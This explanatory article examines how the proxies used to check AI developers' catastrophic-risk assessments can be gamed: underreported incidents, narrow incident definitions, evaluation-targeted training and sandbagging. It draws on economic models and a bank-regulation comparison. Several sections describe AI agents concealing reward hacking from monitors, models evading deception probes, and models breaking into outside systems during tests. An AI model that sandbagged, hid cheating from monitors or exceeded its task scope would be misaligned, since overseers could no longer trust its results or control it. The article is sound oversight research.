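# Gaming of the Measures Used to Check AI Risk Assessments

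## Why indirect measures are used to check AI risk assessments

A risk assessment is an AI developer's own estimate, with reasons, of how likely its system is to cause serious harm. Companies that build the most capable systems publish such estimates for catastrophes, such as a system helping someone make a biological weapon or acting against its operators on a large scale. People who validate a risk assessment check whether it is accurate and may act on what they find. Catastrophes are too rare to show whether an assessment was right, so validators use proxies, which are observable quantities that stand in for the risk. Examples are how often near misses occur, how many incidents a developer reports, and how its models perform on tests. Once a developer's sales, reputation or legal position depends on a proxy, the proxy can improve while the risk stays the same, which is called gaming.

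### What a risk assessment contains and who relies on it

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its first Risk Report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk. For several categories of catastrophe, the report weighs what the models can do against the safeguards around them. In the next edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, the short verdict on misalignment (models acting on aims that nobody intended them to have) depends on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities that testing has not revealed. Later claims hold that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably contain much of the harm if it had. Anthropic lists among the limitations that covert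 capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, may be more common than it believes.

State governments now depend on these documents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from a new model, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part (Mayer Brown, 2025). Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Amendments removed internal-use assessments from the disclosure rules and made these summaries confidential, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Earlier voluntary company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU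 AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Outside reviewers also read the assessments. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, to request external review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) examined the February report's treatment of automated research and concluded that it did not adequately support its verdict of "very low" risk. One reason was that the report used a survey of model use whose sample size, framing and coarse questions made it weak evidence. A later METR review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks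 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data. It concluded that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These reviewers could test the reasoning and some of the facts, but they had no catastrophes to compare the assessments against.

### Why catastrophe cannot be backtested

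A backtest compares predicted losses or harms with those that later occurred. Banks can run one on their trading-risk models, because a daily loss that a bank expects to exceed one day in a hundred should be exceeded two or three times a year. But even this test covers the wrong event, because losses this frequent have very little bearing on the probability of bankruptcy or a financial crash, as the economist Daníelsson (2001) observed in *The Emperor has no Clothes*. Daníelsson thought we will probably never know whether risk management prevents crashes, since the only proof would be a crisis that didn't happen.

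An AI developer with a clean record is in the same position, and a piece of elementary statistics shows how little the clean record is worth. Call one AI system in use for one year a system-year, and suppose that catastrophes arrive at random at a constant rate of *r* per system-year. The chance of seeing none in *T* system-years is then e^(−rT). To find the highest rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve:

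r = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

This is the rule of three. Ten system-years without a catastrophe only bound the yearly rate below about 0.3, so a catastrophe could still happen every three or four years. To support a yearly rate of 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 event-free system-years, or thirty systems running for a century. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) similarly warned surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their series of operations, that a complication that has not yet happened in a series of patients may still happen to the next one.

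The calculation favors AI developers. It assumes a constant rate, but developers keep replacing their systems with more capable ones, so last year's incident-free record partly describes systems no longer in use. It also assumes independent trials, but thirty deployments of one model share that model's flaws, so they provide much less evidence than thirty independent trials would.

The bound of 0.3 should also not be mistaken for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such an upper limit in later calculations to be conservative may backfire, and recommends a candid statement of everything already known about the risk. For AI, an estimate depends almost entirely on that prior knowledge. Suppose one assessor puts the yearly rate of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 20. Ten system-years without a catastrophe have a probability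 of 99% at the first rate and 61% at the second. That record favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.6, though the two rates differ by a factor of fifty. Settling the disagreement requires evidence other than the count of catastrophes.

### What the three proxies should reveal

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters and may have the same causes. If 200 occur in a year and 1 in 10,000 would ordinarily turn into a catastrophe, the implied rate is 0.02 catastrophes a year. Nobody knows that fraction for AI, so people track the trend in the number of near misses, assuming the fraction stays constant.

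An incident report is a developer's record of a harmful or dangerous event, which the developer sends to a regulator or publishes. Reports should show which safeguards fail, how often and in what setting. Under the text of SB 53 reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model.

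An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A dangerous-capability test might check whether a model can break into a computer network, on the reasoning that a model that can't poses little risk of that kind. Good-behaviour tests check how a capable model behaves, for instance whether it keeps to the limits of its task.

The indirect measures overlap, because a single exercise can produce both an evaluation result and a set of incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), for example, covers a hacking test that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran on the model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

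Developers also revise their assessments on indirect evidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The Risk Report with the new rating also downgraded a February verdict and disclosed that filters against bioweapons misuse had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, a gap that lasted eleven months, according to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The company thus learned from indirect evidence that its earlier statement was too favourable, without a catastrophe having to happen first.

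### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and Daníelsson's corollary

The best-known statement of how proxies fail began as a joke about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by steering the quantity of money, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account of the phrase published on a central-banking blog, Goodhart called it a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. Some of the collapse may have been due to chance, since a series picked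 because it looked unusually steady will often look less steady afterwards. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

In what is now called Campbell's law, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. He added that the indicator then distorts the activity it was meant to monitor, a point people often leave out when they describe the law. Campbell compared Chicago's vote counts with its census. People trusted the census more, even though it had far fewer safeguards than the voting, and Campbell thought they were right because no jobs or power had depended on the census for a long time. His reasoning supports using an independent measure, one that the assessed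 party neither produces nor is rewarded on.

Daníelsson applied Goodhart's law to regulation and drew a corollary: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." Risk models treat market losses rather like the weather, which a forecaster can predict but not affect. But when many banks use similar models and limits, a shock pushes them all to sell at once, and the selling makes the losses larger, even if no bank cheats. Daníelsson saw this in the Russian crisis of 1998.

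The corollary goes further than the evidence supports. Goodhart said only that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for control purposes. Some measures remain useful under considerable pressure, and researchers use formal models of gaming to try to work out which ones do and how much pressure they can withstand.

### What a count of reports is made of

For near misses and incidents, a simple identity shows where the pressure can act:

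**reported count = events × share detected × share inside the definition × share reported**

Each share applies to what the previous step left. Suppose 1,000 relevant events happen in a year. The developer detects half of them, 500. The reporting rule covers 40% of those, 200, and the developer reports half of the ones covered:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 100 reports

If the last two shares fall to 0.2 and 0.3, the rule covers 100 of the 500 detected events, and the developer reports 30. A regulator who looked only at the totals would see an apparent 70% improvement, even though the number of events has not changed. The regulator also cannot work out the number of events from the number of reports. A hundred reports could come from 1,000 events with the first set of shares, or from 200 events if the developer detects every one, the rule covers every one and the developer reports half.

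A count of incidents can also rise because a larger share of them is detected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and those contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Marking the company down for the fourth incident would be surveillance bias, the error of judging an organisation worse because it looks harder for problems and so finds more. A developer that expects to be judged this way has a reason to search less thoroughly.

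The number of incidents counted depends partly on how a rule defines them. According to the California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 narrowed certain categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, so near misses in those categories do not count as critical safety incidents under the law.

### Four routes of gaming

| Route | Proxy affected | Direction | Who does it |
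|---|---|---|---|
| Underreporting: failing to report events that fall within the rule | Near-miss counts, incident reports | Down | Developer |
| Narrow definition: a rule that leaves out events relevant to the risk | Near-miss counts, incident reports | Down | Developer, sometimes through the rule-maker |
| Evaluation-targeted training: making a model do well on particular tests, beyond its improvement elsewhere | Evaluation results | Up, on good-behaviour tests | Developer; a model that recognises tests can add to the effect |
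| Sandbagging: deliberate underperformance on an evaluation | Evaluation results | Down, on dangerous-capability tests | Developer or model |

A developer looks safer with a low score on a dangerous-capability test and a high score on a good-behaviour test. A checker who looks only for suspiciously high scores will therefore miss a hacking score that understates the model's ability. Inflated and understated scores also need different remedies. Fresh questions can expose a model that has learned the old ones, but a model that underperforms whenever it recognises a test can do so on fresh questions too.

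All four routes are older than modern AI, and Campbell collected an example of each. Police departments under pressure to solve more crimes failed to record complaints. During a publicised crackdown on crime, offences were reclassified as less serious. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. Schools were also rumoured to give the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that later gains would look larger.

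With AI, the system being tested can do some of the gaming itself. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a comparison with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. An AI developer could do the same on purpose, but a model can also learn to adapt to test conditions without being instructed to. The article goes too far when it describes models as absorbing the lessons of an evaluation while it is under way. A model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during an ordinary evaluation, and the adaptation happens when the developer trains the next version or chooses which version to keep.

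A regulator's options depend on whether the developer or the model is gaming a measure. When a developer does it, employees usually know something and there may be documents, so whistleblowers may be able to report it and penalties may deter it. But if the model is doing it, possibly nobody at the company knows. The developer may then publish a mistaken risk assessment in good faith, and threatening to punish lying would not correct the mistake.

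Developers can also game a measure innocently. A team that tries several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best safety score has selected partly for whatever raises the score on that test. Lawyers tend to read ambiguous reporting rules in their employer's favour. Checkers can contribute to gaming as well. Goodhart noted that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may hold back when they see the regulated party manipulating the result.

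## What formal models predict when a measure is used to judge

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to fail under pressure, but it doesn't specify when or by how much. Formal models give more definite answers. Modelers assume what each party wants, what it can see and what it gives up with each choice, then calculate what it will choose. Several of the models relevant to incident counts and evaluations come from economics, where they were about teachers, polluters and banks.

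### Four ways a measure can part from its goal

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the failures by mechanism. They use G for the goal and M for its proxy measure, and imagine a regulator who accepts only cases where M is high enough. Their examples are about wind speeds and school tests, but each mechanism has a counterpart in AI risk measures.

In regressional Goodhart, M equals G plus random error, so anyone who picks the highest M picks partly for luck. This happens with every inexact measure. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, and chance moves their safety scores as much as real differences in safety do. If both follow a bell curve, the top score will on average be about 2.2 standard deviations of true safety above the mean, but only 1.1 of those will reflect real safety. The developer has still chosen a safer version than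 average, but the published score overstates the improvement by a factor of two.

Extremal Goodhart happens when a relationship that held in ordinary conditions breaks down at the extremes. In the earlier example, 200 near misses a year implied 0.02 catastrophes a year, at 1 catastrophe per 10,000 near misses. If the developer cuts the near misses to 20 by fixing the common, mild kinds, the same ratio implies 0.002 catastrophes a year. But if the remaining 20 carried nearly all the danger from the start, the true rate is still close to 0.02.

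Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the link between M and G, whether or not anyone intends it to. For instance, a company that counts incidents by searching its logs might start keeping them for a month instead of a year because storage is expensive. Staff would then find fewer incidents even though the same number occurred.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. If a government allows a model to be released only when it scores below some limit on a hacking test, a developer that wants to release it has a reason to sandbag the test. Manheim and Garrabrant put the "cobra effect" in this category. The effect is named after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

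The mechanism determines which remedy can work. For example, retesting the winning version removes the luck from its score but does not stop sandbagging. For gaming by the assessed party, *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) suggests combining several measures, choosing among them at random, keeping the choice secret, or choosing only afterwards. These methods all make the measure harder to aim at, but they also reduce fairness and trust, since a developer could reasonably object to a standard it wasn't allowed to see.

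### How rewards draw effort from unmeasured work

A developer that never cheats may still neglect whatever nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why with a model in which a worker divides effort between two tasks. The burden on the worker depends only on the total effort. Some work is pleasant, so a worker on a fixed wage still does a moderate amount and is willing to split it as the employer asks. The employer can measure only one task and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus of α for each unit measured.

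Suppose the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task. On a fixed wage, the worker does some of both tasks. With any bonus for the measured task, the worker spends every hour on it, because an hour on the other earns nothing, and the job becomes worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this result to make sense of a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that a fixed salary would be better, because teachers paid by scores would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the test.

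The all-or-nothing outcome depends on the assumption that the worker can swap effort freely between tasks. More generally, for a worker who doesn't mind risk and does some of both tasks, the best bonus is

α = B₁ − s × B₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of measured and unmeasured effort, and s is the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker withdraws for each extra unit of measured effort. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and s is 0.5, the best bonus is 6. If B₂ rises to 30, the best bonus falls to −5, so the employer does better to discourage the measured task even though it has value. If the tasks support each other, so that s is −0.5, the best bonus with B₂ at 8 is 14.

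For an AI developer, the measured task might be improving a published safety score, and the unmeasured one might be searching for failures that no test covers. If sales depend on the score, the model predicts that staff will spend less time searching and more time raising the score. But if monitoring software that prevents known incidents also turns up new kinds of failure, the model predicts that rewarding a low incident rate would encourage the search.

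Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, with strong incentives only in the first. Applied to AI, this suggests that the people who hunt for unknown failures should not have bonuses that depend on safety scores. The evidence behind the theory comes from other trades. Electronics companies, for example, tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. This evidence shows something about how companies arrange work, but not how much effort would be diverted away from tasks that are hard to measure in an AI company.

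*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to the AI system itself. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the intended task. Here, an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among many qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A share λ of the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation's weights, and the rest follows the developer's true goals.

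Suppose two qualities matter equally, with a weight of 1 each. The evaluation covers only one of them and gives it a weight of 2, and λ is 0.5. The agent then acts as if the covered quality had a weight of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and the other a weight of 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the best split of 100 units of effort is 50 on each quality, but the agent spends 90 on the covered quality and 10 on the other.

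Wang and Huang argue that tools make this worse. Ten tools have 45 pairs that can interact, and a hundred have 4,950. If every tool and every pair needs its own check, and a developer can run only five checks per tool, going from ten tools to a hundred cuts coverage from 91% (50 of 55) to 10% (500 of 5,050). A single test that exercised many pairs at once would weaken the argument.

The paper describes the distortion as inevitable, but that conclusion depends heavily on one assumption. Its formal model assumes that the part of the agent's behaviour that is unaffected by the evaluation follows the developer's goals exactly. An agent that nobody evaluated would then behave perfectly, and evaluation could only do harm. But real AI models get some of their good behaviour from evaluation during training. The formal model is therefore more convincing about where neglect will appear than about whether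 evaluation does harm overall.

### When a firm reports its own incidents

Incident reports raise a different problem because the developer decides whether the regulator hears of an event. The economic theory of this choice builds on Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, a reprint of a 1968 paper). On Becker's account, deterrence depends on the probability of detection multiplied by the size of the sanction. A 10% chance of losing $1 million deters a risk-neutral offender as much as a 50% chance of losing $200,000, and it costs the authorities much less in inspections.

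Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added the option of owning up. A firm that reports a harmful act pays a certain amount *r*. A firm that stays silent faces an inspection with probability *p* and pays a sanction *s* if the inspection exposes the act. The firm therefore reports when

r ≤ p × s

With a sanction of $1 million and a 10% chance of detection, the expected sanction is $100,000. A firm will report if reporting costs no more than that, and will otherwise stay silent. If inspectors overlook a fifth of the violations in the files they examine, the threshold drops to $80,000.

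In Kaplow and Shavell's model, *r* is only a fine, but a developer would also count legal fees, lost customers and bad publicity. If the total is $300,000, the regulator can restore reporting by raising the chance of detection to 30% or the sanction to $3 million.

This makes the number of incident reports an unreliable measure of risk. If a hundred identical incidents occur at firms that all face the threshold of $100,000, the regulator receives a hundred reports when reporting costs $90,000 and none when it costs $110,000. Real developers differ in their costs and their chances of being caught, so the number of reports would still fall as the cost rose, but more gradually. A regulator who treats each report as evidence against the developer adds to *r* and so reduces the number of reports.

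Near misses should be the worst affected because they usually leave no victim to complain, which lowers the chance of detection. If that chance is 1%, a $1 million sanction makes reporting worthwhile only if it costs no more than $10,000.

Reducing the cost of reporting also weakens firms' incentive to prevent incidents. A firm that expects to pay $20,000 for an incident has less reason to prevent it than one that expects to lose $100,000. Kaplow and Shavell solve this by charging firms that report the same amount as the sanction they would expect if they stayed silent. Firms then report and are as careful as before, and the regulator no longer has to investigate those that report.

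Kaplow and Shavell gave three reasons why people fail to report in practice. The discount for reporting may be too small, detection may be unlikely in their particular circumstances, or they may misjudge the risk or not realise they have broken a rule. The last reason seriously limits self-reporting by AI developers, since a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, however large the sanction.

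### When closer monitoring produces less information

In Kaplow and Shavell's formula, a higher chance of detection brings in more reports, which suggests that a regulator should look harder. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) describes a case in which looking harder backfires. In it, a regulator relies on a bank's own risk models, much as AI regulators rely on developers' tests. The bank can build several models and show the regulator only some of them. The regulator chooses in advance how likely it is to discover the others.

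In their worked example, a bank owes $1 and is considering a project that costs $1 and pays either $2 or nothing. Four conditions are equally likely, and nobody knows which one holds until the bank investigates. Because the lenders bear part of any loss, the shareholders can gain from a project that is bad overall.

| Condition | Chance of success | Value of the project to everyone | Gain to the bank's shareholders |
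|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.80 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 40% | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 40% | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The regulator wants the bank to invest only under condition 4, and the shareholders want it to invest under conditions 2 and 4. The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the condition exactly, or a crude one that separates condition 1 from the rest.

Suppose the regulator sees everything. If the bank builds the detailed model, the regulator permits the project only in condition 4, and shareholders gain 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. If the bank has only the crude model, the regulator permits the project in conditions 2, 3 and 4, because it is worthwhile on average across them, and shareholders gain 0.25 × (0.22 − 0.08 + 0.60) = 0.185. So the bank chooses not to build the detailed model, and the project's expected value to everyone is 0.25 × (−0.20 − 0.20 + 0.60) =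 0.05.

If the regulator commits to not looking, the bank builds both models, shows the crude one and privately uses the detailed one to avoid condition 3, where its shareholders would lose. The expected value to everyone rises to 0.25 × (−0.20 + 0.60) = 0.10, twice the value under full monitoring.

If the bank owes only $0.80, its shareholders bear more of the losses, and it builds the detailed model even under full monitoring, so the regulator should monitor fully. In the general version, full monitoring is best when the bank's private gain from knowing more is very high, because the bank will investigate anyway, or very low, because hardly any concession would persuade it to investigate. Lighter monitoring helps when the gain is between these extremes.

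An AI developer is in a similar position if a bad result from an internal test could delay a release. If a regulator demands every result, the developer may run fewer tests, or tests that identify only the obviously dangerous models. The amount the developer discloses would not reliably show whether this had happened, because in the banking model, closer monitoring leads the bank to reveal more to the regulator but learn less overall.

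Severe penalties for knowingly taking a bad risk can also discourage firms from investigating, since a firm that hasn't investigated can't have known the risk was bad. Better public information, however, leads banks in the model to investigate more. Tests by independent evaluators might do the same for AI developers.

Leitner and Yilmaz identify two assumptions as crucial. The first is that the regulator can commit to a level of monitoring but cannot promise to approve a project it judges to be bad from its information. The second is that the bank cannot design a model that groups the best and worst conditions together while separating out the middle ones. They also assume that the regulator can't dictate which model the bank builds. An AI regulator that could require particular tests, and check that the developer had run them properly, would have less reason to limit its monitoring.

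### Penalties that hide cheating by an AI system

The developer faces the same difficulty when it monitors its own AI models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many behaviours, and training makes the rewarded ones more frequent. If a monitor catches the model cheating, the developer can withhold the reward. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, asks whether this stops the cheating or only replaces it with cheating the monitor is less likely to detect.

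In Hochberg's mathematical model, an AI agent works through tasks, some of which are impossible to solve honestly. A solved task earns a reward of 1, and the agent has four options:

- **Honest work** costs *e* on a solvable task and so pays 1 − *e*. On an unsolvable task the agent gives up and gets 0.
- **Overt cheating** costs *k* and earns the full reward unless the monitor detects it, which happens with probability *d₁*. Under a penalty it pays (1 − *d₁*) − *k*.
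- **Concealed cheating** costs a further *c*, and the monitor detects it with a lower probability, *d₂*. Under a penalty it pays (1 − *d₂*) − *c* − *k*.
- **Reporting the task as unsolvable** pays nothing unless the developer introduces a reward for it.

Take an unsolvable task with *d₁* = 0.9, *d₂* = 0.3, *c* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.05.

| Action on an unsolvable task | Before the penalty | Reward withheld if detected | No reward for any cheating |
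|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheat overtly | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Cheat in a concealed way | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| Report the task as unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the penalty, overt cheating is the agent's best strategy, and the monitor flags 90% of these tasks. Afterwards, concealed cheating is the best strategy, and the monitor flags 30%. Flags fall by two thirds, but the agent still cheats on every unsolvable task. A developer who judged the penalty by the number of flags would think it had mostly worked.

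Two conditions produce this outcome. The penalty that concealment avoids must exceed the burden of concealing, which means *d₁* − *d₂* > *c*, and here 0.6 is well above 0.1. Concealed cheating must also have a higher payoff than giving up. The monitor would have to catch more than 1 − *c* − *k* = 85% of concealed cheating to reverse this.

A fine on top of the lost reward can work, but only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest behaviour. If the monitor never accuses an honest agent, the fine in this example must exceed about 1.8 times the reward (0.55 / 0.3). In Hochberg's own example, where the monitor catches 10% of concealed cheating, the fine must exceed 8.7 times the reward.

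On tasks that the agent can solve, the same penalty may restore honest work. If honest work reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2, it yields 0.8 on a task that is certainly solvable, against 0.55 for concealed cheating. An unsure agent compares 0.55 with 0.8 multiplied by the probability that the task is solvable, so it works honestly as long as it puts the chance of an unsolvable task below about 31%. The agent therefore cheats and conceals it on the tasks it is least confident of solving, including some that it could have solved.

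If concealed cheating is rare when the penalty begins, training may take a while to make it common, so the penalty can appear to work in early checks and fail later.

#### Two alternatives to a penalty

Removing the reward for cheating altogether, for example by repairing the flawed test that the agent was exploiting, makes both kinds of cheating less rewarding than giving up, so concealment has no advantage. But developers rely on their monitors to reveal which flaws to repair, so cheating that exploits a flaw the monitors miss is still rewarded.

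Developers can also keep the penalty and reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task is unsolvable. In the example, the reward must exceed 0.55. With a reward of 0.6 and no checks on the reports, the agent would report every task it thought had more than a 25% chance of being unsolvable, so it would abandon some that it would otherwise have attempted honestly. Checking about 12% of reports, and giving no reward for false ones, would raise this threshold back to 31%. But the right checking rate depends on how much concealed cheating the monitor misses, which the developer can't determine from the monitor's flags.

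In Hochberg's simulations of a small neural network, the outcome depended on whether the reward for reports was introduced before the penalty. When the two were introduced together, concealed cheating still prevailed at the end of 50 of 100 runs. When the reward came first, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reports.

According to Hochberg, OpenAI's practice has some of both features. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI announced that its graders would also reward models for identifying broken tasks. When its misalignment monitors flag a sample, OpenAI leaves the training rewards unchanged because, it says, changing them could teach models concealment.

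#### The divergence test

A falling number of flags can't distinguish cheating that has stopped from cheating that the monitor misses. Hochberg proposes a second monitor, which the developer uses neither in training nor in choosing between versions of the model. Suppose it detects overt cheating as often as the training monitor does, but catches 70% of concealed cheating instead of 30%. If 20% of tasks are unsolvable and the agent cheats on exactly those, the training monitor flags 6% of all tasks and the independent one flags 14%. The expected difference is

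(0.7 − 0.3) × 0.2 = 0.08

If the cheating had stopped, neither monitor would flag anything and the difference would be zero. The test doesn't need many tasks. In Hochberg's example, the agent conceals cheating on 30% of tasks. If the independent monitor catches 60% of those cases, a sample of 48 tasks gives an 80% chance of detecting the concealed cheating. The same chance requires 175 tasks if the monitor catches only 30%.

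A positive result is easier to trust than a negative one. The test finds nothing if the cheating escapes both monitors equally often, and an agent that recognises when the second monitor is running can also defeat the test. But two monitors may disagree for other reasons, such as different rates of false alarms, so the developer first has to measure their error rates on cases where it knows the answer. A real difference shows that concealed cheating exists, but not that the penalty caused it.

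#### What 266 training runs showed

Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study of AI models that write code. Training rewarded each model for passing a visible test and penalised it according to the score from a probe, a detector that checks the model's internal activity for signs of deception. The researchers held back further tests. Hochberg compared the share of answers that passed the visible test with the share that passed all the tests. A large gap means that many answers passed the visible test but were wrong. Ordinary errors can also cause a gap, so it doesn't prove deliberate cheating.

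Low probe scores were poor evidence of good behaviour. Of the 119 runs that scored 0.1 or less, 75 had gaps above 10 percentage points. Training can change the activity that a probe reads, so the *Atlas* also reports scores from the same probe applied to the original model's internal response to the trained model's answers. Hochberg used these scores as a second check, with the same limit of 0.1. It flagged 52 of the 119 runs, 42 of which had gaps above 10 points. Only the held-back tests revealed that 33 of the 67 runs that passed both checks also had gaps above 10 points, 19 of them above 30.

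The runs do not show that penalties made matters worse. Gaps above 30 points were rarer at higher penalties:

| Strength of the penalty | Runs | Runs with a gap above 30 points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 21 | 72% |
| 1 | 86 | 46 | 53% |
| 3 | 90 | 31 | 34% |
| 10 | 90 | 13 | 14% |

(The 266 runs do not include the 29 without a penalty.) This pattern is compatible with Hochberg's equations, in which a large enough penalty can remove cheating if the detector is good enough. It counts against the simpler claim that penalising detected cheating always leads to hidden cheating. But it is a weak test of either idea, because the penalties applied from the start of training, not after someone had discovered a failure, and the released runs do not include the detection rates and costs needed to apply the equations.

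Other experiments suggest that the detector's accuracy matters a great deal. In one by Cundy and Gleave, which Hochberg summarises, models trained against a less accurate lie detector learned to evade it and deceived in over 85% of their responses. With a more accurate detector, or with stronger limits on how far training could move the models from their starting point, they answered honestly.

### Quantities that nobody has measured

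These models all predict the direction of an effect under stated assumptions, and their numbers are illustrative. None includes an estimate of how likely a regulator is to discover an AI incident that a developer has kept quiet, how much business a developer loses by reporting one, or how many hours of searching for unknown failures a company gives up to raise a published score. Hochberg calls the paper's parameter values illustrative and says that whether the payoff conditions apply to training large language models remains untested.

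Without such figures, the models can't settle some practical questions. Under Kaplow and Shavell's formula, a higher chance of detection is better because it brings in more reports. But Leitner and Yilmaz show that a higher chance of discovery may lead a firm to investigate less. Both effects could apply to the same AI developer, and which one is larger depends on the penalties, the developer's own need for the information and the regulator's power to require tests.

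Some of the missing quantities are hard to measure even from inside a company. In the worked example of concealed cheating, the monitor flagged 30% of unsolvable tasks while the agent cheated on all of them. It would also flag 30% if the agent cheated overtly on a third of them and gave up on the rest, since 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. The developer sees the same count in both cases, so it needs other evidence to tell them apart. Banks have left a better record than AI developers because their trading losses are frequent enough to backtest.

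## Banks that reported their own risk

In 1996 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors that drafts international standards, introduced rules that let large banks estimate the risk of their own trading. Regulators use the estimate to decide how much capital a bank must have. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. It is expensive to raise, so a lower risk estimate saves the bank money. An AI developer has a similar incentive to report low risk if its permission to release a model depends on its own risk assessment.

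### Value-at-risk and the traffic-light backtest

Banks call the estimate value-at-risk, or VaR. At the usual 99% level, it is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Banks usually convert it to a ten-day figure by multiplying it by √10, and regulators multiply the result by at least 3. A bank with a daily VaR of $20 million therefore needs roughly this much capital:

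$20 million × √10 × 3 ≈ $190 million

If it reported $16 million instead, it would need only about $152 million.

To discourage underreporting, regulators backtest the estimates. They count the exceptions, which are days when the bank lost more than its reported VaR. An accurate model should produce two or three a year. The count puts the bank in one of three zones, which Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) describe in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*:

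| Zone | Exceptions in the past year | Multiplier | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | None |
| Yellow | 5–9 | Between 3 and 4, rising with the count | The bank must show that its model is sound, and may have to supply more data |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | Regulators treat the model as inaccurate and can suspend it |

The backtest catches large understatements of risk more reliably than small ones. Suppose daily losses are independent and follow a bell curve. A bank with a perfectly accurate model still has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone in a given year. A bank that reports 10% less than its true VaR will have losses above the reported figure on 1.8% of days, and will stay in the green zone in about half of all years. If it reports 20% less, it will stay there in only about one year in ten.

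A bank that underreports its risk saves capital immediately, while any penalty comes later. Begley and colleagues therefore expected banks to be most tempted to underreport when they are short of capital. Kaplow and Shavell's theory of self-reporting doesn't account for money being much scarcer at some times than at others.

### Trading banks that ran short of capital

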